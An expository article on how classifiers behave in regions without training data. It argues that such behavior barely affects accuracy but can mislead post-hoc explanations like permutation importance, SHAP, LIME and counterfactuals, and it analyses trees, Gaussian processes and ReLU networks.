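# Classifier behavior where there is no training data: why it can be harmless for prediction and misleading for explanation

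## Background: how a classifier answers where it has no data, and how explanations come to ask it there

A classifier is a function that assigns every possible input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, or the brightness of each pixel in an image. The classes might be "repays" and "defaults" for the applicant, or the ten digits for the image. A learning algorithm picks the function from a large family of candidates, mainly by how well each one reproduces the correct classes of the examples in the training data. Developers hold back other examples, the test data, and the share of these that the classifier gets right is its test accuracy. They usually assume that the training data, the test data and the cases that come up in use all follow the same probability distribution, called the data distribution.

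With only two features, one can draw a classifier as a map by coloring each point of the plane according to the class the classifier returns there. The lines where the color changes are the decision boundary. A standard classifier returns a class for every input, so every part of the map has a color, including the far corners where there are no examples.

### What the data settle and what they leave open

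The support of a data distribution is the part of the input space where the distribution puts probability. Anything outside the support is a region without data. For a table with a handful of columns, the support may leave out only some odd combinations, such as a retired eight-year-old. For images, it leaves out nearly everything. A grayscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, and setting them at random almost always produces noise rather than a handwritten digit. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) reviews the manifold hypothesis, which generalizes this observation to the claim that data with very many features lie on or near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. In terms of probability, the whole support lies on that surface. Inputs away from it are called "off-manifold".

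There may well be several such surfaces. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites 2023 experiments by Brown and colleagues in which images of each class seemed to share a common support, disconnected from the supports of other classes. If that is right, every gradual path from a picture of a 3 to a picture of an 8 must cross a region without data.

The training data alone cannot determine which class a classifier returns where it has no data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with a counting argument. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* classes, and the training data give the class of *m* inputs. Then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions agree with the training data. At any unobserved input, each class is returned by the same number of these functions, *k*^(*n*−*m*−1). The paper's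 example is an unknown function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, which is observed to send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, and so sends 0 to 0. But *x* + (*x*−4)(*x*−8)(*x*−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the three observations equally well and sends 0 to 9.

The preference for the first function has to come from outside the data. It comes from inductive bias, the built-in preferences by which a learning method chooses among functions that fit the training data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. A learner needs such a bias to generalize beyond those examples. The same bias determines the function's values both in the small gaps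 between neighboring training examples and in the large regions far from all of them. Researchers can use test data to check how well the bias worked in the small gaps, but not in the distant regions, because no test examples fall there.

A toy case, small enough to hold in the head, will be useful throughout. Take two yes/no features that always agree, as when a clinic enters the same test result in two columns. Half of all patients have the features (0,0) and belong to class 0; the other half have (1,1) and belong to class 1. The input space has four cells, and two of them, (0,1) and (1,0), are empty. By the count above, four classifiers fit these data perfectly:

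| Classifier | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first feature | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the second feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "And": class 1 only if both features are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Or": class 1 if either feature is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four classifiers differ only in the empty cells. The learning algorithm, and perhaps chance in a particular training run, determines which one a developer gets.

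### The claim, and two maps of the iris data

Model behavior of this kind is an artifact, which means that it comes from the learning method or the accidents of training and no evidence in the data supports it. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier makes "questionable improvisations" in areas where it has no training data. The paper calls these "not harmful in the context of prediction", but argues that an explanation based on one may be undesirable because the person who receives it cannot connect it to anything already known. In the paper's example, if a diagnostic tool gave a physician an explanation that no existing medical cases supported, the explanation would be useless and possibly dangerous.

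The paper gives more support for the claim that artifacts can mislead explanations than for the claim that they can be harmless for prediction. It backs the first with a definition and experiments that measure how often one popular type of explanation lands on an artifact. For the second, it offers only a remark in parentheses that people want a classifier to generalize to new observations. That is a reason for a classifier to return answers at unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that bad answers there do no harm, which needs a separate argument.

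Laugel and colleagues trained two classifiers on 80% of a two-dimensional version of the iris data, a standard teaching set of flower measurements, and mapped their predictions across the plane. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each dividing the plane into rectangles with horizontal and vertical lines. The other was a support vector classifier, which places its boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes and can bend it into smooth curves. Both had an accuracy of 0.78 on the held-out flowers, but their maps look quite different. The random forest's map has a small red square inside a dark blue region, while the support vector classifier's has a red area in the top left corner, far from any training example. Comparing test accuracy alone would give no reason to prefer either classifier and would not reveal the square or the corner area.

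The figure shows artifacts from two sources. The red square comes from poor robustness. A robust classifier's output doesn't change when an input changes in small, irrelevant ways, but here a slight shift in a petal measurement moves a flower from blue to red and back again, although nothing in the surrounding data justifies it. The red corner comes from compulsion, meaning that the classifier must return a class for every point, even where there is no training data. The paper is not quite consistent about the cause of the corner, since the caption attributes it to distance from the data and the main text to the classifier's complexity. Both probably contribute. Even a straight-line boundary gives the far corners a color, but only a flexible one can put a separate patch there.

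The square lies among the flowers, so a new flower could land in it and get the wrong label. This would be rare because the square is small, but it would reduce accuracy. If the top left corner lies outside the support, no flower will ever land there. The claim that these answers are harmless for prediction is therefore safer for forced answers far from the data than for pockets in the populated region, where it holds only approximately.

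The sources of such regions can't each be assigned to one type of classifier, because tuning matters as well as the learning method. A companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), describes a support vector classifier trained on the same kind of iris data with one setting deliberately high. This time it produced two small red regions with no training examples in them, and its test accuracy was 0.73. The paper attributes the regions to strong regularization, a strong pull toward simple boundaries, but a high value of that setting usually means weak regularization, which would explain the regions better. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019), by the same group, reports that the learning method makes a large difference to how many such regions arise.

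### Four kinds of explanation and the inputs they query

This doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions for real flowers, but it becomes a concern with post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's predictions produced afterward. The person producing the explanation often has only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the predictions but can't see the training data or the model's inner workings. The natural way to find out how a feature affects a prediction is to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. But the changed input may not resemble any real one. A method's query distribution is the distribution of the inputs at which it evaluates the model, and for the most popular methods it differs from the data distribution.

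Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, measures how much a model relies on one feature across a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles that feature's column among the examples, leaves the other columns alone, and records how much the model's error rises. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) writes the importance of feature *j* as the sum over all examples of *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) − *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)), where *L* is the loss, *y* the true answer, *x* the original example and *x*′ the same example with a shuffled value in place *j*. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses a ratio instead of a difference, so a value of 2 means the loss doubles when the feature is shuffled.

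Either way, the model receives rows that combine values from two different examples. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a medical dataset records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives retired children as another example of such "impossible data". These rows arise because the features depend on one another. If the features were independent, a shuffled row would be as plausible as a real one. In the four-cell example, the features are completely dependent, so any row that shuffling changes ends up in an empty cell.

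Shapley attribution explains a single prediction using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the features of the case one at a time, records how much each one shifts the prediction, and averages those shifts over all possible orders. Most models need a complete input, so the features not yet added must be given some values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, defines these values conditionally, so that the absent features take values that occur in the data together with the known ones. To make computation easier, it then offers an approximation that assumes the features are independent and draws the absent ones without regard to the known ones. Later writers call this second approach interventional. It gives the model hybrid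 inputs much like those of permutation importance. Which approach is right depends on what an explanation should describe, which is disputed.

Local surrogate models approximate the classifier near one case with a model simple enough to read. The best known is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It generates many altered copies of the case, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Copies of a text have random words removed, and copies of an image have random patches grayed out. The weighting favors copies near the case being explained, but these can still be far from the data. For example, a photograph of a dog with two patches grayed out is close to the original by most measures, but cameras do not produce such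 pictures.

A counterfactual example describes what would have had to be different for a model to give another output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a counterfactual, a program searches for an input *x*′ that minimizes λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′). The first term penalizes the gap between the model's output and the desired output *y*′, and the second penalizes distance from the original case *x*. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. The search queries the model at every point it tries, and no term in the formula accounts for whether anyone like *x*′ exists.

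Wachter and colleagues recognized this danger, writing that it is at least as important for a solution to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the starting point. In their first attempt, they took a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and searched for the changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they allowed only the two real codes, it produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. This was partly because the distance measure ignored how much each feature normally varies. Rescaling it returned the grade averages to a normal range, but this does not ensure that a combination of individually normal values is one that occurs.

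Counterfactual search is also more sensitive to a single artifact than the other methods are. Permutation importance, Shapley attribution and LIME all combine the model's outputs at many inputs, so one strange output shifts the result only a little. A counterfactual search returns one input, the nearest it finds where the class changes. If there is a red square close to a blue flower, the search is likely to stop there.

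## The mathematical argument: why accuracy does not depend on regions without data, and when it does

Laugel and colleagues gave no real argument for the claim that artifacts are harmless for prediction, but there is a short one. It starts from a classifier's risk, which is its expected loss on a randomly drawn case:

*R*_*P*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

Here *P* is the data distribution, *X* is an input, *Y* is its true class and ℓ is the loss. The simplest choice is 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the predicted class is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the risk is the error rate.

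Suppose two classifiers *f* and *g* agree everywhere on the support of *P* and differ outside it. A case drawn from *P* falls in the support with probability 1, so *f*(*X*) and *g*(*X*) are equal with probability 1. Their losses are then equal with probability 1 too, so their average losses *R*_*P*(*f*) and *R*_*P*(*g*) are equal. Even if *g* were changed to return random classes everywhere outside the support, its accuracy and its score on any test set drawn from *P* would stay the same.

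This result applies only to classifiers that agree on the support, so it doesn't show that artifacts are harmless in general. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this agreement. For example, the two iris classifiers were equally accurate, but the random forest's red square lay among the flowers. Two classifiers that agree on the support can also both be inaccurate.

### The empty cells in prediction and in explanation

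In the clinic example, every patient has the features (0,0) or (1,1), and all four classifiers label every patient correctly. Suppose an analyst measures the permutation importance of the first feature by replacing each patient's value with that of a randomly chosen patient. A (0,0) patient then becomes (1,0) half the time, and a (1,1) patient becomes (0,1) half the time. So half of the queries used to compute the importance fall in cells that contain no patients and therefore have zero weight in the risk.

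The classifiers' answers in those cells then decide the result:

| Classifier | Error on patients | Error after shuffling feature 1 | Error after shuffling feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first feature | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Copy the second feature | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| "And" | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| "Or" | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Since the original error is zero, the last two columns are the importances. Depending on which classifier training produced, the analyst will report that only the first feature matters, only the second, or both equally. Each report describes its classifier correctly, but an analyst who took it as a finding about patients would be mistaken, because the two features never vary separately in the clinic's data.

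Other explanation methods can query empty cells more often than shuffling one column does. Suppose the clinic had entered the same result in ten columns, and a method set each column to 0 or 1 by a separate coin toss. Only 2 of the 1,024 possible rows occur in practice, so about 99.8% of the queries would fall in empty cells.

A single inequality covers both prediction and explanation. Let *E* be the region where *f* and *g* may disagree, and let *Q* be any distribution of cases. Outside *E* the two classifiers have the same loss on every case, and inside *E* their 0-1 losses differ by at most 1. Therefore

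|*R*_*Q*(*f*) − *R*_*Q*(*g*)| ≤ *Q*(*E*).

If *Q* is the data distribution and *E* lies outside its support, the right-hand side is 0, which gives the result above. If *Q* is the distribution of shuffled rows, the right-hand side is one half, and the two copying classifiers differ by exactly that much.

### How much can go wrong in deployment

Deployed inputs may not follow the data distribution. If a deployed input falls in *E* with probability *q*, the inequality limits the difference between the two classifiers' error rates to *q*. This limit is 0.1 percentage points when *q* is 0.001 and 20 percentage points when *q* is 0.2. The difference reaches the limit only if one classifier is right and the other wrong on every deployed input in *E*.

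When some mistakes count more than others, the bound rises to *qM*, where *M* is the largest possible loss. If a missed tumor counts as much as 100 ordinary mistakes, even *q* = 0.001 allows a difference of 0.1 ordinary mistakes per patient. For losses without a maximum, such as squared error in predicting a number, there is no bound. The bound also covers only differences between classifiers, so it doesn't limit how much both get worse if the relation between features and classes changes inside the support.

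"Harmless" therefore depends on *q* staying small, and there are at least three ways it can grow.

The first is a shift in the population. Suppose the clinic opens a second site where the staff leave the second feature at 0. Every positive patient there is recorded as (1,0). If the site sees a fifth of all patients and half of them are positive, *q* is 0.1. The classifier that copies the first feature still makes no mistakes, but the one that copies the second now misclassifies 10% of all patients.

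Something similar happens with real images. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find tumors in tissue images from three hospitals. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random tumor image above a random normal one, was about 0.998 for those hospitals and 0.754 for a new hospital. The new hospital stained its tissue differently, which put its colors about 3 standard deviations away from the training colors. Re-rendering every image in one common stain raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984, and standardizing the color channels of each image separately raised it to 0.987. Applying one fixed random recoloring to every image lowered it to 0.631, so the correction had to adapt to each image. It is unclear whether the new images lay outside the support, but they were clearly in a part of the input space where the training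 data gave little guidance.

The second is a deliberate search for errors. An attacker who chooses the inputs can make *q* equal to 1 for those inputs, and the bound then allows any error rate. Such an attack can be specific to one network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a simple network with a random first layer and a trained second layer, in the limit of very large networks and datasets. Two networks that differ only in their random first layer have indistinguishable error on the training distribution. Yet an attacker can choose a small shift that, when added to every input, roughly triples the error of one network and hardly affects the other. The training inputs all lie on the surface of a sphere, so the shift moves almost all of them just off the support.

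People can also change their own features in response to a classifier's decisions. An applicant who learns that a lender rewards one feature may raise it without raising the others that normally rise with it, producing a combination that is absent from the training data. An explanation can prompt such a change. A counterfactual example in a region without data does not affect the lender's accuracy until an applicant acts on it and the lender has to classify a real application in that region.

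A developer who knows where *E* is can estimate *q* by checking how often deployed inputs fall in it. If none of 3,000 independent inputs does, then *q* is below about 0.001 with 95% confidence. Finding *E* is harder, because a finite sample can't establish the exact support. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) proves this with a curve of length 2π that may have an extra branch of length ε. The chance that *N* sampled points all miss the branch is (2π/(2π+ε))^*N*, or about 85% for ε = 0.01 and *N* = 100. Missing the branch barely affects accuracy if the distribution stays the same, because only 0.16% of inputs fall on it.

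### Underspecification: equal accuracy with different behavior

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk. Similar risk is a weaker condition than agreement on the support, since two predictors with the same error rate may make their errors on different cases. Some of the disagreement they report therefore occurs on ordinary inputs rather than in regions without data.

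Its image experiment shows both kinds. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but a typical pair disagreed on 16% of the images. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones.

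A genetic example in the same paper is closer to the clinic's duplicated column. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers building a risk score often keep only one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure, each using different variants to represent the clusters. The scores performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, probably because variants that are interchangeable in one population are less so in another.

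Even a small model can be underspecified. The paper's smallest example is the standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with *D* = 4 days and β = 0.35 with *D* = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. The early curves are practically the same, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and 36% in the second. The paper reports pairs of values whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. Here the region without data is the later course of the epidemic, which every forecast has to cover.

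*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) later applied the idea to explanations by searching for accurate neural networks with interpretations as different as possible. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the search found three networks that shared no important genes with the networks from ten ordinary training runs. Because the search aimed for differences, this result shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

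More of the usual test data would not settle such cases, but a few well-chosen examples might. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest test that decides between two candidates. In the clinic example, one patient with features (1,0) and a known diagnosis would distinguish the classifier that copies the first feature from the one that copies the second. Distinguishing all four classifiers requires one diagnosed patient in each empty cell.

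### Extrapolation as an identifiability problem

Aguilar and colleagues put a number on how little the data can say. They consider two candidate processes that might have generated the data. Within the range covered by the training data, the two differ by at most ε, measured as a root-mean-square difference. The analyst has *n* observations, with random noise of standard deviation σ. The paper proves that for any method of choosing between the candidates from these data, the probability of choosing correctly, in the worse of the two cases, is at most

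Φ(√*n* · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 200 observations, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, this comes to 0.842. More data or less noise raises the limit toward 1, and then it no longer constrains anything. But if the candidates agree exactly within the range, ε is 0 and the limit is one half at every sample size. The analyst might as well toss a coin. This is the situation of two classifiers that agree on the support.

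The paper's main illustration is the sine function and a polynomial of degree 9 that approximates it. The two differ by about 0.2% between −π and π, but the gap is roughly 100,000 times as large between π and 3π. A network trained on sine values in the first interval had an average error of 0.3% there and 155.9% in the second. The researchers then trained the same architecture with sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x*, and the error was 0.3% in both intervals. The first network failed because of its inductive bias. The theorem does not explain this failure, as the paper acknowledges, because the data contained no noise, so an ideal method could have told the sine from the polynomial.

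The second network's success shows that an answer without evidence in the data can still be right. Its sine and cosine inputs built in the assumption that the function repeats, which happened to be true although the training interval could not confirm it.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, prove that training data can determine the effects of unseen combinations of features. Their training data have only one active feature at a time, as when researchers have tested each drug alone and want to predict the effect of giving several together. The result requires the outcome to be a sum of separate curves for the features and nonlinear functions of weighted sums of the features, with the random noise entering inside those nonlinear functions. Several further conditions apply, and their neural network implementation doesn't enforce all of them.

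A result of this kind would not apply to the clinic example. The two features there never vary separately, so even a weighted sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ fits equally well with any two weights that have the same total. Where the conditions hold, an explanation based on unseen combinations can be sound, but we can trust it only as much as we trust the assumed form.

Data from just outside the training range help a great deal when they are available. Aguilar and colleagues tried 300 times to pick the right one of four candidate sets of input features for the sine problem. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, picked the right set 244 times, while validation on a thin strip just beyond the training range picked it all 300 times.

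### Why this is not the no-free-lunch theorem

The risk argument is distinct from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. The theorem states that, averaged over all possible ways to assign classes to inputs, every learning algorithm has the same error on inputs outside its training sample. The counting argument with *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions rests on the same idea. The theorem's implications for prediction are pessimistic because it covers all inputs missing from the sample, including the many that will turn up later. The risk argument is reassuring because it concerns only inputs that the distribution never produces.

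Aguilar and colleagues point out that the two problems also have opposite remedies. Assuming that the true function is smooth or simple removes the no-free-lunch problem, because nearby examples then carry information about one another. That assumption doesn't help us choose between the sine and the polynomial, which are both smooth and simple, but data from beyond the training range would. More data wouldn't remove the no-free-lunch problem. If classes were assigned to inputs independently and at random, each new example would reveal only its own class.

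The no-free-lunch theorem does not undermine a measured test accuracy either. With 10,000 test examples drawn independently from the distribution of interest, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time, however irregular the true function is. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) discusses Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald's view that a learning algorithm is justified only relative to its assumptions. Test data can check the results of those assumptions only on the support of the test distribution.

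### Doesn't prediction extrapolate too?

A serious objection to the claim that accuracy doesn't depend on regions without data is that, with many features, almost every new input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex shape that contains all the examples. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as classifying an input inside the hull and extrapolation as classifying one outside it. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, by a known theorem, it takes about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* examples to keep almost every new input from falling outside the hull, which is some 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions.

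Real images behave similarly, even after a network has processed them. The researchers randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each image. With 10 numbers, at least 90% of the test images in each of three standard datasets fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. If "a region without data" means the space outside the hull, nearly all test accuracy comes from such regions, and the claim that they don't matter for prediction is false.

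The risk argument, however, depends on the support of the distribution that produced the sample, not on the sample's hull. A fresh test image comes from the same distribution as the training images, so it lies in the support with probability 1, whether or not it lies in the hull. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) has an example in which new points almost always fall outside the hull. A distribution puts nearly all its probability on the edge of a circle and a small share ε inside. The hull of any finite sample covers at most ε of the probability, because its straight sides cut across the interior and touch the edge only at the corners.

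Parts of the hull may also contain no data, as *Everything all at once* (2025) notes for studies of chemical exposures. In the clinic's data, the hull is the line from (0,0) to (1,1), and no patient lies between its ends. The pixel-by-pixel average of a 3 and an 8 from a set of training images is in the hull of that set, but it doesn't look like anything a person would write.

The manifold is a third notion, a hypothesis about the shape of the support. New images can lie on the manifold and still fall outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues simulated data on a one-dimensional curve winding through many dimensions. They found that the number of examples needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. But new points can still be close to old ones when distance is measured along the curve.

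Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used this point to answer the objection. He took small networks trained on digits and on photographs, and compressed the activity of their last 128 neurons to eight numbers, or even four, while preserving the networks' accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull. Their being inside is weak evidence on its own, because compression tends to push points inside. Balestriero and colleagues had shown this with the corners of a cube in many dimensions. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but eight popular methods for picturing the corners in two dimensions fail to preserve this property.

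Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether falling outside the hull affected accuracy. When he compressed the representation to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell outside, and an image's distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much better than whether it was inside the hull. In the full space of 128 neurons, too, the images the networks got right were closer to the training data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions extrapolate from the hull while staying close to interpolation on the manifold. He also thinks networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold, which is compatible with high test accuracy but is a problem for explanation methods that query the network there.

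The support also has a weakness as a dividing line between regions with and without data. Adding a little random noise to every pixel turns a thin surface into a thin layer with as many dimensions as the input space. If the noise is normally distributed, every part of the input space has nonzero probability, so the support is the entire space and no region is strictly without data. The bound with *q* still works because it needs only a region of low probability. For example, if a single feature is normally distributed, values more than four standard deviations from the mean have a total probability of about 0.00006, so changing a classifier's answers there can change its accuracy by at most about 0.006 percentage points. But an explanation method that tried values spaced evenly within eight standard deviations of the mean would make half its queries there.

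## How different classifiers fill the empty regions: theorems and measurements

The answers an explanation method gets from such queries depend on the type of classifier. For several common types, the formula that turns an input into an answer is simple enough to work out how the classifier behaves far from the data.

### Trees repeat their outermost answer

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, such as whether income exceeds £60,000, until each input ends up in a leaf. Every input in a leaf gets the same answer, which is the most common class among the leaf's training examples or, if the user wants probabilities, the share of each class. The outermost leaves extend without limit. If £60,000 is the highest income threshold in a lender's tree, applicants who earn £61,000 and £61 million get the same answer, other features being equal. A random forest averages many trees,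 so it is also constant beyond the last threshold in any of them. If 98% of the training examples in an outermost leaf repaid their loans, the tree gives a 98% probability of repayment everywhere in that leaf, however far the input is from the training data.

Trees that predict numbers behave the same way. In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) note that these trees' predictions cannot leave the range of the training values and are often overconfident outside the support of the training data.

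In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) predicted the annual fuel use of cargo ships from the ships' characteristics and hourly tracking data. After training on 2019 and 2020, every fitted model came within a few percent of total fuel use in 2021. They then held out the largest or the smallest quarter of the dry bulk ships and trained on the rest. Tree-based models tended to predict too little fuel for the largest ships and too much for the smallest, as would happen if they repeated the value at the edge of the training data. Linear models tended to have a smaller gap.

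Training on one type of ship and predicting the other was harder still. At least 90% of the ships in each held-out fleet lay farther from the training fleet than 95% of the training ships themselves. The tree-based models made large errors in both directions, though part of the error may come from a real difference in how the two fleets burn fuel.

Kasahara and colleagues also used a variant of the partial dependence plot, a common explanation method that changes one feature for every example and averages the predictions. They changed every ship's speed at sea by the same percentage and added up the predicted fuel use. Engine power rises with roughly the cube of speed, but the predictions of the purely data-driven models hardly changed. In a cost-benefit calculation, models that followed the engineering relationship implied that the benefits of slowing ships down exceed the costs, while models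 with a flat response to speed implied that they don't.

The trees' outermost leaves explain only a modest part of this flat response. When the researchers replaced reported fuel use with the output of the engineering formula, so that they knew the correct response, the tree-based models departed from it mainly at the edges of the speed range. Most of the ships with altered speeds remained close to the training data. An accurate model can therefore respond wrongly to a feature even at inputs near the training data.

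### Gaussian processes and radial-basis networks lose confidence with distance

A Gaussian process starts from a prior, which consists of a mean function *m* and a kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) that describes how closely the values at two inputs go together. After training on the inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, its prediction at a new input *x* is

*m*(*x*) + Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ),

where the training data determine the numbers *c*ᵢ. Most users choose a kernel that fades with distance, such as exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*′‖²). Far from the data every term in the sum is then close to 0, so the prediction returns to the prior mean and its uncertainty returns to the prior uncertainty. A two-class Gaussian process classifier converts the value to a probability with an S-shaped curve, so a prior mean of zero becomes a probability of one half. With other kernels this need not happen. A linear kernel gives predictions that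 keep growing, and a periodic one gives predictions that repeat.

Andonovikj and colleagues used this property to improve how trees extrapolate. They put a Gaussian process in each leaf, and it gradually replaces the leaf's usual prediction as an input moves away from the leaf's training examples. On simulated data, the ordinary tree's predictions were constant outside the training range, while the new tree's predictions continued the trend with widening error bands.

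A radial-basis network gives each class *k* a score that is a sum of bumps centered on the training examples, *f*ₖ(*x*) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ₗ‖²). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(*f*ₖ) by the sum over all classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, calculated how far from the data these probabilities become nearly equal. Let *r* be the distance to the nearest training example and *K* the number of classes. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let α be the largest of these sums. If

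*r*² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + *K*ε)),

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/*K*. The reason is that two class scores can differ by at most α exp(−γ*r*²). The condition makes this at most ln(1 + *K*ε), which is too small to move any probability by more than ε.

With γ = 1, α = 10, two classes and ε = 0.05, ln(1.1) is about 0.095, the ratio is about 105, and its logarithm is about 4.65, so *r* must be at least 2.2. At any point farther than that from every training example, both class probabilities are between 45% and 55%.

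The classifier still returns the class with the higher probability, however small the difference. A support vector classifier with the same kind of bumps also adds a constant to its score, and far from the data this constant alone determines the class. An explanation method could detect the uncertainty from the probabilities, but not from the returned class alone.

### ReLU networks become certain along almost every ray

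Many neural networks alternate weighted sums with the function max(0, *t*), called ReLU. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the score of class *k* is ⟨*v*ₖ, *x*⟩ + *a*ₖ, where the vector *v*ₖ contains the slopes and *a*ₖ is a constant. Hein and colleagues proved that if no two classes have the same slopes in any region, then for almost every input *x*, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1 as we multiply *x* by larger and larger numbers.

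The proof has three steps:

1. The ray of inputs *tx* eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and there are only finitely many to pass through.
2. In that last region, the score of class *k* is *t*⟨*v*ₖ, *x*⟩ + *a*ₖ. One class has the largest ⟨*v*ₖ, *x*⟩, except for inputs where two classes tie exactly. Because the slopes differ, these ties fill no volume, hence the "almost" in the theorem.
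3. The leading class's advantage over each other class grows in proportion to *t*, plus a constant. Its probability is 1 divided by 1 + Σ exp(−advantage), which tends to 1.

With two classes, a score advantage of about 6.9 is enough for 99.9% confidence. If the advantage starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network reaches that confidence after about 14 units. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only increases the distance needed.

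The condition on identical rows rules out the case where two leading classes' scores have the same slopes, so that neither outgrows the other. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

They also checked the theorem on images, by multiplying random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the resulting images were invalid because their pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. But when they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

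Some designs prevent this. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input, keeps the scores bounded. Confidence then cannot tend to 1, but it can still be high, because the bound may allow an advantage as large as 6.9. Batch normalization guarantees bounded scores only on the training set.

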